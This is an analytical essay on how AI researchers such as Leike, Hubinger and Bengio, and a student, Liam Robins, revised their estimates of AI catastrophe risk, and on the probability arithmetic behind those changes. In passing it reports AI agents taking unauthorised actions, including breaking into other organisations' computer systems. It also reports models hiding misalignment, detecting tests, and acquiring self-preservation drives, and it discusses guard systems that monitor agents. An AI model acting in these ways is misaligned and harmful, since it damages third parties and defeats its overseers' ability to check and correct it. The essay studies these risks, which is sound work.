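By the end of 2025, Leike thought an automated alignment researcher was in sight. According to *Alignment is not solved*, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, doing the audits and reading most of the transcripts. It had also passed the brainstorming interview the team gives job candidates. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

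Leike offers several ways around the grading problem. Some areas of alignment research already have automatic measures of progress. Models with poor research judgment could try a large number of ideas, and researchers could then keep the best results and have models replicate them several times. Even if people kept making the research judgments, automating the engineering would let them do far more.

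One reader of the post replied that the greater danger is many similar mistakes. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different errors and criticise one another. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may share a blind spot. It is also impossible to check the model's judgment separately, because a model that writes an experiment's code makes dozens of small choices about what to plot and which patterns to mention, and any of them could be subtly wrong. Repeating a result, as Leike suggests, gives little protection if the same model makes the same mistake each time.

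### Evan Hubinger's contrary reading

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, which looks for ways that alignment could fail. In late 2025 he published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document he had written for colleagues. He agrees with Leike about current models. He says that if he had to choose, he would probably pick the values that Claude 3 Opus would hold after ideal reflection over those of an average person. But he is still very worried about the future.

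Hubinger uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, landing on the moon with Apollo, or solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Training away visible misbehaviour is the steam-engine level, and Hubinger expects Anthropic to manage it. He doesn't think that success would be much evidence about whether alignment will prove as hard as Apollo. Every misaligned model so far has been easy to catch, because it either wrote out its bad intentions in its reasoning or misbehaved openly in made-up scenarios. He expects more capable models to hide their misalignment better.

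He and Leike therefore disagree about how likely the good results of 2025 would have been if alignment proves very hard. Suppose these results had a 90% chance of occurring in worlds where alignment stays manageable. If the difficulty would usually have appeared by now in worlds where alignment is very hard, the results might have had only a 45% chance there, half as high. Someone who gave the hard worlds a 50% probability should then drop to 33%. If the difficulty mostly appears once models exceed human abilities, the results might have had an 80% chance in the hard worlds too, and the same person should drop only to 47%.

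Hubinger's own revision is a small example of how to handle partly expected news. In early 2024 he estimated the chance that each of three causes of misalignment would be catastrophic. Two years later, he gave a new figure for only one of them.

| Cause of misalignment | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character the model already knows how to play | 10–15% | No new figure |
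| Long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, reward models for seeking power | 20–25% | No new figure |

The first cause now looks less likely because models have grown much larger without it appearing. Hubinger points out that he and his co-authors had already argued in early 2023 that this danger was small, so it was never his main worry. He still considers the third cause the most serious, and thinks companies have not yet done enough training of that kind to test it.

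The chance that at least one of the three causes proves catastrophic falls from 37% to 34%. This calculation uses the midpoints of his ranges and assumes that the causes are independent and that the last two figures haven't changed. The odds fall by a factor of 2.6 for the first cause alone, but by only 1.1 for all three together, because the first cause was a minor part of the total risk.

Hubinger thinks using AI to do alignment research is a very good plan, but he doubts it removes the need for people to tackle the hard problems now. Aligning the automated researcher might require solving some of them. People need to understand the problems to judge the system's work, and a race between companies might not leave enough time at the end. Leike was among the colleagues who commented on Hubinger's document, so each man had probably heard the other's arguments.

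Researchers outside Anthropic also differ in how much the evidence has changed their views. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI. He cut it from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment, which divides his odds by about 12 at the midpoints. He thinks current models are better aligned than he had expected, which makes him optimistic about using AI to supervise AI. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that basic methods for overseeing AI had worked better than he had expected, but he expects a lot to break down once models are far beyond human abilities.

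### Bengio's design

Bengio became more hopeful for a different reason. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reported that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because of his work at LawZero. Three years earlier he had felt desperate and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem, but he was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals.

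Bengio's optimism did not come from the good behaviour of chatbots. He told Goldman that AI agents had progressed exponentially, as he had expected, and that he was worried their growing autonomy would make them less predictable and more dangerous. At Davos the same month, he compared today's AI to a cute baby tiger that might or might not grow into a dangerous adult, Pomeroy and Whiting report in *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*.

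Bengio thinks both main stages of training give AI systems goals that nobody chose. Models first learn to imitate people, and pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for achieving goals, which encourages them to seek whatever helps them do so. He describes the companies' attempts to correct each fault as a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse keeps growing. Leike's results with Opus 4.5 look like a success for the companies, but Bengio points out that advanced models often detect when they are being tested.

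A Scientist AI would learn to estimate what is true instead of what a person would say. Bengio explained how in an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

1. Developers take much the same text that current models learn from and mark almost all of it as things that somebody said. They mark a small part as fact, such as proven theorems and the output of computer programs.
2. The model learns to explain why people said what they said, using hypotheses about the world. If many people say that the Earth is flat, the best explanation may be that they share a false belief.
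3. Users can then ask for the probability that a statement is true, phrased as a fact and not as something a person might say.

The model is trained only on how well it explains existing data, not on the consequences of its answers. Bengio compares it to a climate model, which has no preference about what people do with its forecasts. Its first use would be to guard other companies' agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. Later, developers could build an agent from it by asking it which actions would achieve a user's goal safely.

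Bengio had held the general idea for almost two years. He told 80,000 Hours that he became more hopeful mainly because of about eight months of mathematical work, which turned his intuitions into precise conditions. Under those conditions, he says, the system would be astronomically unlikely to achieve any harmful goal that an untrained network couldn't achieve by luck. His optimism grew with the mathematics rather than when he first had the idea, which fits his explanation. But in April he had not yet published the mathematics, so few others could judge whether it justified his confidence.

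### Whether it can arrive in time

Robert Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports in his summary that critics think Scientist AI may come too late to matter, because leading AI systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors and hoped for hundreds of millions from governments, but a full-sized model would cost billions. Bengio thought the version able to act as an agent might take years.

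Bengio raised the problem before Wiblin could ask him about it directly. He answered that he can't accept even a 1% chance that everyone dies. He said that with stakes that high and a promising theory, it would be irrational not to try, even without a guarantee of success.

Bengio's reply is a good argument for funding LawZero, but it doesn't show that the work will finish in time. A project with a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe may be worth funding, but that chance can't justify a large fall in p(doom). His argument would be just as strong if he hadn't become more hopeful.

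Bengio addresses the timing better elsewhere in the interview. He wants to produce something useful at every stage, starting with a rough version of the guard, which would reduce the risk from existing agents and leave more time for the rest. LawZero could make one fairly quickly by training an existing model further. But the mathematical guarantees apply only to a model trained from scratch under the right conditions, so the version most likely to be ready in time lacks the guarantees that made him more hopeful. He thinks it would probably be fine anyway, which is a reasonable guess but a much weaker claim than the one behind his optimism.

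Adoption is another obstacle. In the comments on Wiblin's summary, one reader argued that a system that gives advice will lose to one that acts, using the example of an army that gets aiming advice from its AI fighting an army whose AI does the shooting. Another imagined a Scientist AI that correctly put the chance of doom at 88.5%. This reader expected a few sensible people to listen, others not to ask, and some to build superintelligence anyway for fear that somebody more reckless would build it first. The same reader thought the design would be more promising after a global ban on superintelligent AI. Bengio agrees that technical safety isn't enough and wants a coalition of countries to develop AI together under a treaty.

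Bengio and Wiblin also disagreed about how much a guarantee is worth. Wiblin suggested that fixing the worst faults of current systems might cut the risk by 40 points, from 50% to 10%, and that eliminating the last 10 points would be only a quarter as valuable. Bengio replied that eliminating them would be infinitely better on a logarithmic scale. Both calculations are correct, but only Wiblin's measures how many lives would be saved.

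### Inside information and self-interest

Leike and Bengio know more about their own projects than almost anyone else. Leike can see unreleased versions of Claude, failed experiments, and the effects of particular training data. Bengio knows how each step of his proof works and which assumptions gave him trouble. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded, recommends paying attention to Leike because he is one of the people who will judge whether the technical problems have been solved.

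Each man also has reasons to want his own work to succeed. Suppose a neutral expert would praise a project 80% of the time if it works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The expert's praise multiplies the odds that it works by 4. If the project's leader would praise it 95% of the time if it works and 60% of the time if it doesn't, the leader's praise multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. These figures are invented, but they show why a reader should change their estimate less than the researcher did, even if the researcher is honest and better informed than the expert.

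Bengio has written and spoken about this kind of bias for years. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he looked for a psychological explanation of the sharp disagreements between leading researchers and called for more humility. In January 2026 he told Goldman that AI companies are prone to motivated cognition, in which people shut out ideas that would damage their self-image.

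Bengio was describing the companies and his own past, not his new hope. He had known the arguments about losing control of AI for more than a decade, had read some of the research, and had supervised a student who was very worried. But he paid little attention because, as he told 80,000 Hours, he wanted to feel good about his work. He thinks he needed another emotion, love for his children, to overcome that. In the same interview, he said that wanting to feel good about their work biases everyone, "including me". The bias that kept him from seeing the danger in his research could also lead him to overlook flaws in his solution.

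Bengio's wish to be reassured can't fully explain the change, though, because he had that wish long before he became more hopeful. In 2023 he wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would really like to be convinced that there was no need to worry. He asked people for arguments, but for a long time none persuaded him. His optimism grew in the same year that he founded LawZero to pursue one particular solution. That solution needs money and staff, and the case for supporting it is strongest if current AI is very dangerous and LawZero has the answer, both of which he believes.

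Leike's position is less suspicious in one respect, because he already worked at Anthropic when he wrote the worried memo. He became more pessimistic in early 2025 despite the job, so it probably wasn't the only reason he became more optimistic later. He also volunteers facts that don't help his case, such as the year of poor results on tasks that are hard to grade. Outsiders can test the finished models, whereas in April 2026 they couldn't yet read Bengio's proof or try a full Scientist AI.

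Hubinger also works at Anthropic and has much of the same information as Leike, but he reached a gloomier conclusion, so working there evidently doesn't determine a person's view. Their particular jobs may still matter. Leike's team tries to make models safe, and progress shows that it is succeeding, while Hubinger's team looks for failures, and its work is most valuable if serious ones lie ahead. Each has reached the conclusion that makes his own work look worthwhile. That may be bias, or his view may be why he chose the job.

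Wiblin objected to this style of argument. He finds it frustrating when people dismiss AI risk by saying that worried researchers have read too much science fiction, just as those people would be frustrated to be told that they only want to feel good about their jobs. Bengio agreed that it is necessary to answer the arguments one by one. For Bengio's argument, that means checking the proof, and for Leike's, it means finding out whether models that behave well in audits also behave well elsewhere.

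### Since the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had taken unauthorised actions, including breaking into other organisations' computer systems. Since then, neither Leike nor Bengio seems to have published a new estimate or withdrawn what he said in January. Hubinger reportedly put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10% in September. That figure isn't comparable with his earlier ones, which concerned particular causes of misalignment and had no time limit.

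The disclosures bear most directly on Leike's reason. He became more hopeful because audits found much less misbehaviour and simple training had nearly eliminated one serious kind. Harmful actions outside the audits suggest either that the audits miss something important or that the fixes don't carry over to new situations. He could still be right, since an agent can do damage by pursuing an assigned task too single-mindedly, without trying to deceive its makers, and more training may correct that too. But if he became more hopeful because models can be steered, his hopes should have fallen at least a little, as they did in early 2025.

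Bengio has less reason to change his mind about current agents, because he already expected them to become more dangerous. The incidents are also not evidence about whether his mathematics is right. They could make companies more willing to pay for an independent guard, which would improve the chances of adoption, but they suggest that the guard is already needed, before LawZero has had time to build it.

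## Liam Robins, 2025 and 2026: a large discount, later withdrawn

Unlike Leike and Bengio, Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, published nearly every number he used. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (June 2025), he worked through a list of arguments that put the risk above 30%, then discounted the result to about 3%. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (August 2026), he called the discounting "completely wrong" and withdrew most of it. Although his published estimate rose, the case is also relevant to estimates that fell, because anyone can check which steps produced his very large initial reduction.

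### Eleven claims and an inside view

Robins took his arguments from Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and puts the chance of doom at roughly 50%. Shapira had listed eleven claims, and a person must accept at least one of them to reject doom. Robins merged the fifth and sixth into one question about whether people could stop a misaligned AGI. He gave no number for the eleventh claim, that worrying about AI doom is bad reasoning.

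| Claim | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| People will notice a misaligned AGI and stop it | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50%, then 25% | 25% |
| People can align superintelligence | 20% | 20% |
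| Aligned superintelligence brings peace | 80% | 80% |
| Unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% |

He combined the answers in a flowchart. The following reconstruction reproduces his totals for both years. With the 25% answer about conquest, the 2025 chance of a successful takeover by misaligned AI is the chance that every relevant claim fails:

0.85 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.99 = 27.7%

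In another 49.2% of futures, superintelligence arrives but no misaligned system tries to take over. He gives peace an 80% chance in these futures, so a fifth of them go badly. That adds 9.8 points and brings his inside-view estimate to 37.5%.

So about a quarter of his inside view comes from dangers such as permanent dictatorship, and people could survive many of these. Yet he described his discounted 2025 figure as the chance that "you and everybody you love will be dead" within 15 years.

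The multiplication also assumes that the claims are independent. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a debate with Robins recorded a few weeks after the first post, Shapira warned that they aren't. Moral goodness, a lack of interest in conquest and successful alignment are three ways for AI to end up with acceptable goals. The chance that at least one works is 58% if they are independent, but 30% if the less likely ones work only when the most likely one does. The lower figure raises the inside view to about 51%, so double counting can make an estimate too low even before anyone discounts it.

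### The three discounts

Robins thought that three considerations outside the list should lower his estimate, and he multiplied it by a number for each.

| Consideration | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Past predictions of humanity's doom have all failed | 0.75 |
| Superforecasters give very low estimates | 0.2 |
| AI developers and senior officials seem calm | 0.6 |

He kept the first discount small because the heuristic is so broad. His discount for the superforecasters was the largest because he thought that when they disagreed with him, the mistake was more likely his. He argued that the insiders could see the most advanced systems and would stop if they expected to die.

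The multipliers combine to 0.09. Robins called them Bayes factors, but he multiplied the probability by them, and a Bayes factor multiplies the odds. Multiplying the odds by 0.09 would have lowered 37.5% to 5.1%, not 3.4%. The day after the post appeared, a commenter called Jason noticed that the final estimate could not exceed 9%, whatever the eleven claims implied. Someone certain of doom would have ended up at 9%, whereas applying a Bayes factor of 0.09 to the odds would have left them certain.

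### Why there are two headline figures for 2025

The version of 12 June gave 2.76%. At that point Robins put the chance that AI wouldn't try to conquer the universe at 50%, which made his inside view 30.63%, and 30.63% × 0.09 is 2.76%.

He then read an Anthropic paper on agentic misalignment, the kind of misbehaviour that Leike's team later trained out of Claude. According to Shapira's transcript, Robins cut the chance that AGI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%, which lowered his answer to the conquest question to 25% and raised his inside view to 37.5%. Applying the same discounts then gave 3.38%. He updated his blog with the new headline on 23 June, but a copy on a forum still has the old one.

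During the debate he softened the three discounts to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, and his estimate rose to about 8%, though he said his gut feeling was still about 5%. In 2026 he measured his rise from 3.38% and didn't mention the 8%, so the change looks more sudden than it was.

### Did the discounts come from a feeling?

Robins wrote in 2026 that he had reduced the inside-view estimate because it "seemed far too high for me". In the 2025 post, he said that before writing it he had believed p(doom) was between 1% and 5%, and that, like many people, he had reached this view mostly through vibes. His calculation gave a result in the middle of that range. He warned readers that this was a red flag for confirmation bias, though he said he hadn't set out to confirm his old view. Jason guessed that Robins would have picked different discounts if the eleven claims had led to a different estimate.

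When Shapira pressed him on this, Robins replied that his intuition was 3% because he had already been thinking about superforecasters and the other considerations. That may be true. He also left the discounts alone when his inside view rose from 30.6% to 37.5%, although he could have adjusted them to stay at 2.76%. But the discounts divided his odds by 17, far more than the yardstick of 5 from the 2023 panel. A reduction that large probably came partly from a feeling that the first answer must be wrong.

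### How much the discounts overlapped

Superforecasters usually begin by asking how often similar things have happened, so they had probably already allowed for failed prophecies. Robins applied a separate discount for insiders' secret knowledge, but like the superforecasters, he didn't have access to that knowledge and could see only that insiders seemed calm and AI companies were carrying on as usual. In the debate he described superforecasters and insiders together as experts who disagreed with him.

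The insider discount also repeats an argument from the inside view. When Robins estimated the chance that people would stop a misaligned AGI, he argued that the companies have no death wish and would react to a serious threat. He then discounted the total because developers and officials aren't suicidal.

If the superforecasters had already accounted for the other two considerations, Robins should have applied only the multiplier of 0.2. That would have given 7.5%, more than twice his published figure.

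Even the 0.2 relied on a poor comparison. He cited an average of 0.12% from the 2023 expert panel, but that was the median of its sceptics, whom the organisers had picked for their low estimates. Jeroen Willems pointed out in the comments that such a group is poor evidence of what superforecasters in general would say. Peter Wildeford, who took part in the study, put his own p(doom) at 20% to 30% but the chance of literal extinction below 5%. Someone who compares a broad estimate with a narrow one can easily change their own because of a disagreement that is partly about definitions.

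### The new formula

By August 2026 Robins's inside view was 42.22%. He replaced the three multipliers with a weighted average, which gave the superforecasters 60% of the weight and his own view 40%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The 0.88% is the superforecasters' median estimate, from a survey in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI causes the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Robins gives their other medians as 0.1% by 2030 and 2.4% by 2100. He gave their estimates less weight because their skill is in short-range questions with clear answers, and because they had badly underestimated AI progress.

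He says the 60% is "largely arbitrary" and that he could have averaged logarithmically instead. The table, which is not his, shows how much the result depends on those two choices.

| Weight on superforecasters | Ordinary average | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21.6% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| 70% | 13.3% | 3.2% |
| 80% | 9.1% | 2.1% |

With the same 60% weight, averaging log odds would have put him at 4.9%, close to his 2025 estimate. Each extra ten percentage points of weight on the superforecasters lowers the ordinary average by about four points. Their exact figure barely affects that average, as in Alexander's case.

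The survey is also a reason to be cautious about lowering the weight. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. They are more worried than the superforecasters, but 2% is still about a twentieth of Robins's inside view, so ignorance of AI can't explain most of the gap.

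The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes a smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, is 70%. The experts' median is 62%. The superforecasters disagree with Robins mainly about how likely the harm is to become extreme.

### Matching the dates and the definitions

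The inside view requires AGI by 2040, while the 0.88% covers the period to 2050. The two dates are reasonably consistent if a catastrophe could take several years to follow AGI. Robins puts his inside view at more than 42% by 2050, and the "more than" makes sense because AGI might first arrive in the 2040s. His 2025 post was less consistent, because it discounted a chance of doom by 2040 based on an estimate that ran to 2100.

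Changing the date has little effect on the new total. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 would give 16.9%, and their figure for 2100 would give 18.3%.

The definitions match less well. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is a much broader category than extinction, but it excludes a permanent, bloodless dictatorship. Robins writes that people should specify what they mean by doom, but he doesn't do so for his own headline. If he counted only takeovers by misaligned AI, his inside view would be 32.9% and the formula would give 13.7%. That would lower the formula's result by nearly four points, which is more than any effect of the dates.

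### Is past survival evidence?

Robins gave two reasons for dropping the discount for failed prophecies. He now thinks most earlier prophets of doom were cranks or religious zealots, and he notes that leading AI experts are warning about their own field. The only other case he recognises of experts doing this is nuclear weapons, which is too narrow because biologists have also warned about engineered pathogens. But he is right that a failed religious prophecy is little evidence about whether a technical warning is correct.

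His other reason is that nobody would be left to notice if humanity had died out, so people can't treat their survival as evidence of safety. In the debate, Shapira made the point more precisely by comparing a world in which humanity goes extinct in 2027 with one in which it survives much longer. Up to 2027, people in both worlds observe that humanity has never gone extinct, so the observation is equally likely in either world and its Bayes factor is 1.

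Shapira's argument works for a danger that has only just appeared. Earlier generations had no superintelligence to survive, so their survival doesn't show that superintelligence is safe. Robins makes the stronger claim that survival can't be evidence at all. The philosopher John Leslie popularized a counterexample in which a prisoner faces a firing squad and every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have lived to see them hit him, yet he has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. In the same way, a long history of survival is some evidence that the dangers humanity faced were not very deadly.

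The original discount was also based on predictions that weren't about extinction. In 2025 Robins had listed Malthusians, who expected population to outgrow the food supply, and people who expected a worldwide totalitarian state. Some people would have survived either disaster and recorded it, so the failure of those predictions is ordinary evidence that people who forecast disaster tend to exaggerate. It is weak evidence about AI, but the argument from survival doesn't invalidate it. A better reason for dropping the discount is that the superforecasters have probably taken the same history into account.

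### Insiders who stopped being calm

Robins called his earlier trust in insiders "incredibly politically naive". Developers may think the benefits justify the risk, may not mind if AI replaces humanity, or may want to stop but feel they can't while rivals continue. Officials may have missed the danger or feared for their careers. If so, their silence was never good evidence of safety.

Commenters had told Robins much of this in June 2025. One who identified as a government official advised him to ignore officials' views entirely, saying he overestimated what they knew. Another quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". Shapira reminded him that the heads of leading companies had signed a public statement comparing the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. So even in 2025, insiders were less calm than Robins had assumed when he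 applied the discount.

Robins also says that people inside the AI companies have since changed their position. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior management, signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI development. In the debate a year earlier, Robins had said he would make the insider discount much weaker if people inside the companies began to signal that they were worried, and he has since changed his estimate in that direction.

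His two explanations call for different corrections, however. If insiders' silence carried no information, the discount was a mistake and removing it was enough. If calm insiders were evidence of safety, alarmed insiders should be evidence of danger, and he should have replaced 0.6 with a number above 1. He only removed the discount, which fits the first explanation better.

### Separating new evidence from a new method

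Robins says most of the rise came from changing his model. This part uses his figures to estimate how much, but the arithmetic is not his.

Only three of his answers about the eleven claims changed after June 2025. Greater confidence in AGI by 2040 would have raised his inside view by 4.4 points on its own, and so would his reduced hope that intelligence brings goodness. His greater confidence that people would stop a misaligned AGI would have lowered it by 3.5. The agent incidents of 2026 affected two of these answers in opposite directions. They showed AI systems doing things the systems admitted were wrong, but they also gave people a warning before any catastrophe. (He writes that the past year disproved the idea of a sudden jump to extreme danger, which is too strong, since small incidents now don't rule out a jump later.)

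Robins had halved his estimate of the chance that AI wouldn't try to conquer the universe, from 50% to 25%, because of a paper on misbehaving agents. Leike reported in January 2026 that simple training had almost eliminated that misbehaviour, yet Robins wrote that nothing in the past year had changed his estimate. The later incidents may have offset the good news, or he may think that a fault developers have to train away doesn't count as alignment by default. If he had returned to 50%, his inside view would have been 34.4%, lower than in 2025.

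The inside view rose by 4.7 points in total, while the published estimate rose by 14. The share of that 14-point rise due to the new answers depends on which change is applied first.

| Order of the changes | After the first change | Added by new answers | Added by new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answers, then new method | 3.8% | 0.4 points | 13.6 points |
| New method, then new answers | 15.5% | 1.9 points | 12.2 points |

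Under the old method, each extra point of inside view added 0.09 points to the final estimate. Under the new one, it adds 0.4. The same 4.7 points are therefore worth over four times as much if the method changes first. Neither order is the correct one, just as there is no single answer to how much of a rectangle's extra area came from its width when both sides grew. (Treating the whole 2025 discount as one Bayes factor, applied to the odds, would give 4.1% after the new answers, an increase of 0.7 points.)

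The change of method can be divided further, again in one of several possible orders.

| Step | Estimate afterwards | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Published in June 2025 | 3.4% | |
| Remove the discount for failed prophecies | 4.5% | 1.1 |
| Remove the discount for calm insiders | 7.5% | 3.0 |
| Cut the superforecasters' weight from 80% to 60% | 15.0% | 7.5 |
| Use 0.88% as their estimate instead of zero | 15.5% | 0.5 |
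| Update the inside view | 17.4% | 1.9 |

In the third and fourth steps, multiplying a probability by 0.2 has the same effect as giving 80% of the weight to someone whose estimate is zero, and Robins himself describes his old discount as an 80% weight. Lowering that weight to 60% doubled the share given to his own view, from 20% to 40%. When the steps are taken in this order, more than half of the total rise comes from that change.

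Robins reports that the superforecasters' 2026 estimates were higher than in earlier waves of the same survey. But in 2025 he cited a different study, with another definition and date, and his formula used no figure from it. The half point is therefore partly new evidence and partly a change in what he measured.

Some of the other "method" steps were also responses to events. The Olympiad gold medal result came a month after his first post, and he cites the superforecasters' failure to expect it as a reason to trust them less. The insiders' statement came a year later. New evidence about the eleven claims explains at most 1.9 of the 14 points, but new evidence about whom to trust explains some of the rest. His figures don't show how much, because he didn't record how far each event lowered his trust.

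### What a written calculation makes possible

Young did not quantify his considerations, so readers could only guess which ones had lowered his estimate. Robins's readers could examine the multiplier of 0.2 directly. Within a day, Jason found that the discounts controlled the result, 14 months before Robins withdrew most of them. When Robins changed his mind, he could replace those steps without reconsidering everything else.

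Anyone who lowers an estimate can keep the same kind of record, listing the inside view, the size of each later adjustment, and the reason for it. Choosing the adjustments before calculating the inside view would be even better, because someone who already knows the result can pick whatever discount brings it back to a comfortable number. Robins didn't do this in either year, so his 60% is as easy to adjust towards a preferred answer as his 0.2 was.

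Some critics think such calculations do more harm than good. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a repost of a 2024 essay, argues that p(doom) serves mainly to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". The description fits the headline figure of 2.76% rather well, since Robins began with an intuition of 1% to 5% and ended with an estimate given to three significant figures. The essay says policymakers should understand that estimates of existential risk don't come from a validated model, but it doesn't object to forecasting in general.

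A written calculation doesn't supply that validation, but it lets a policymaker see that the estimate of 17.42% would have been 13.3% with slightly more deference and 4.9% with a different kind of average. Robins says he isn't especially confident in his estimate and has wide error bars in both directions.
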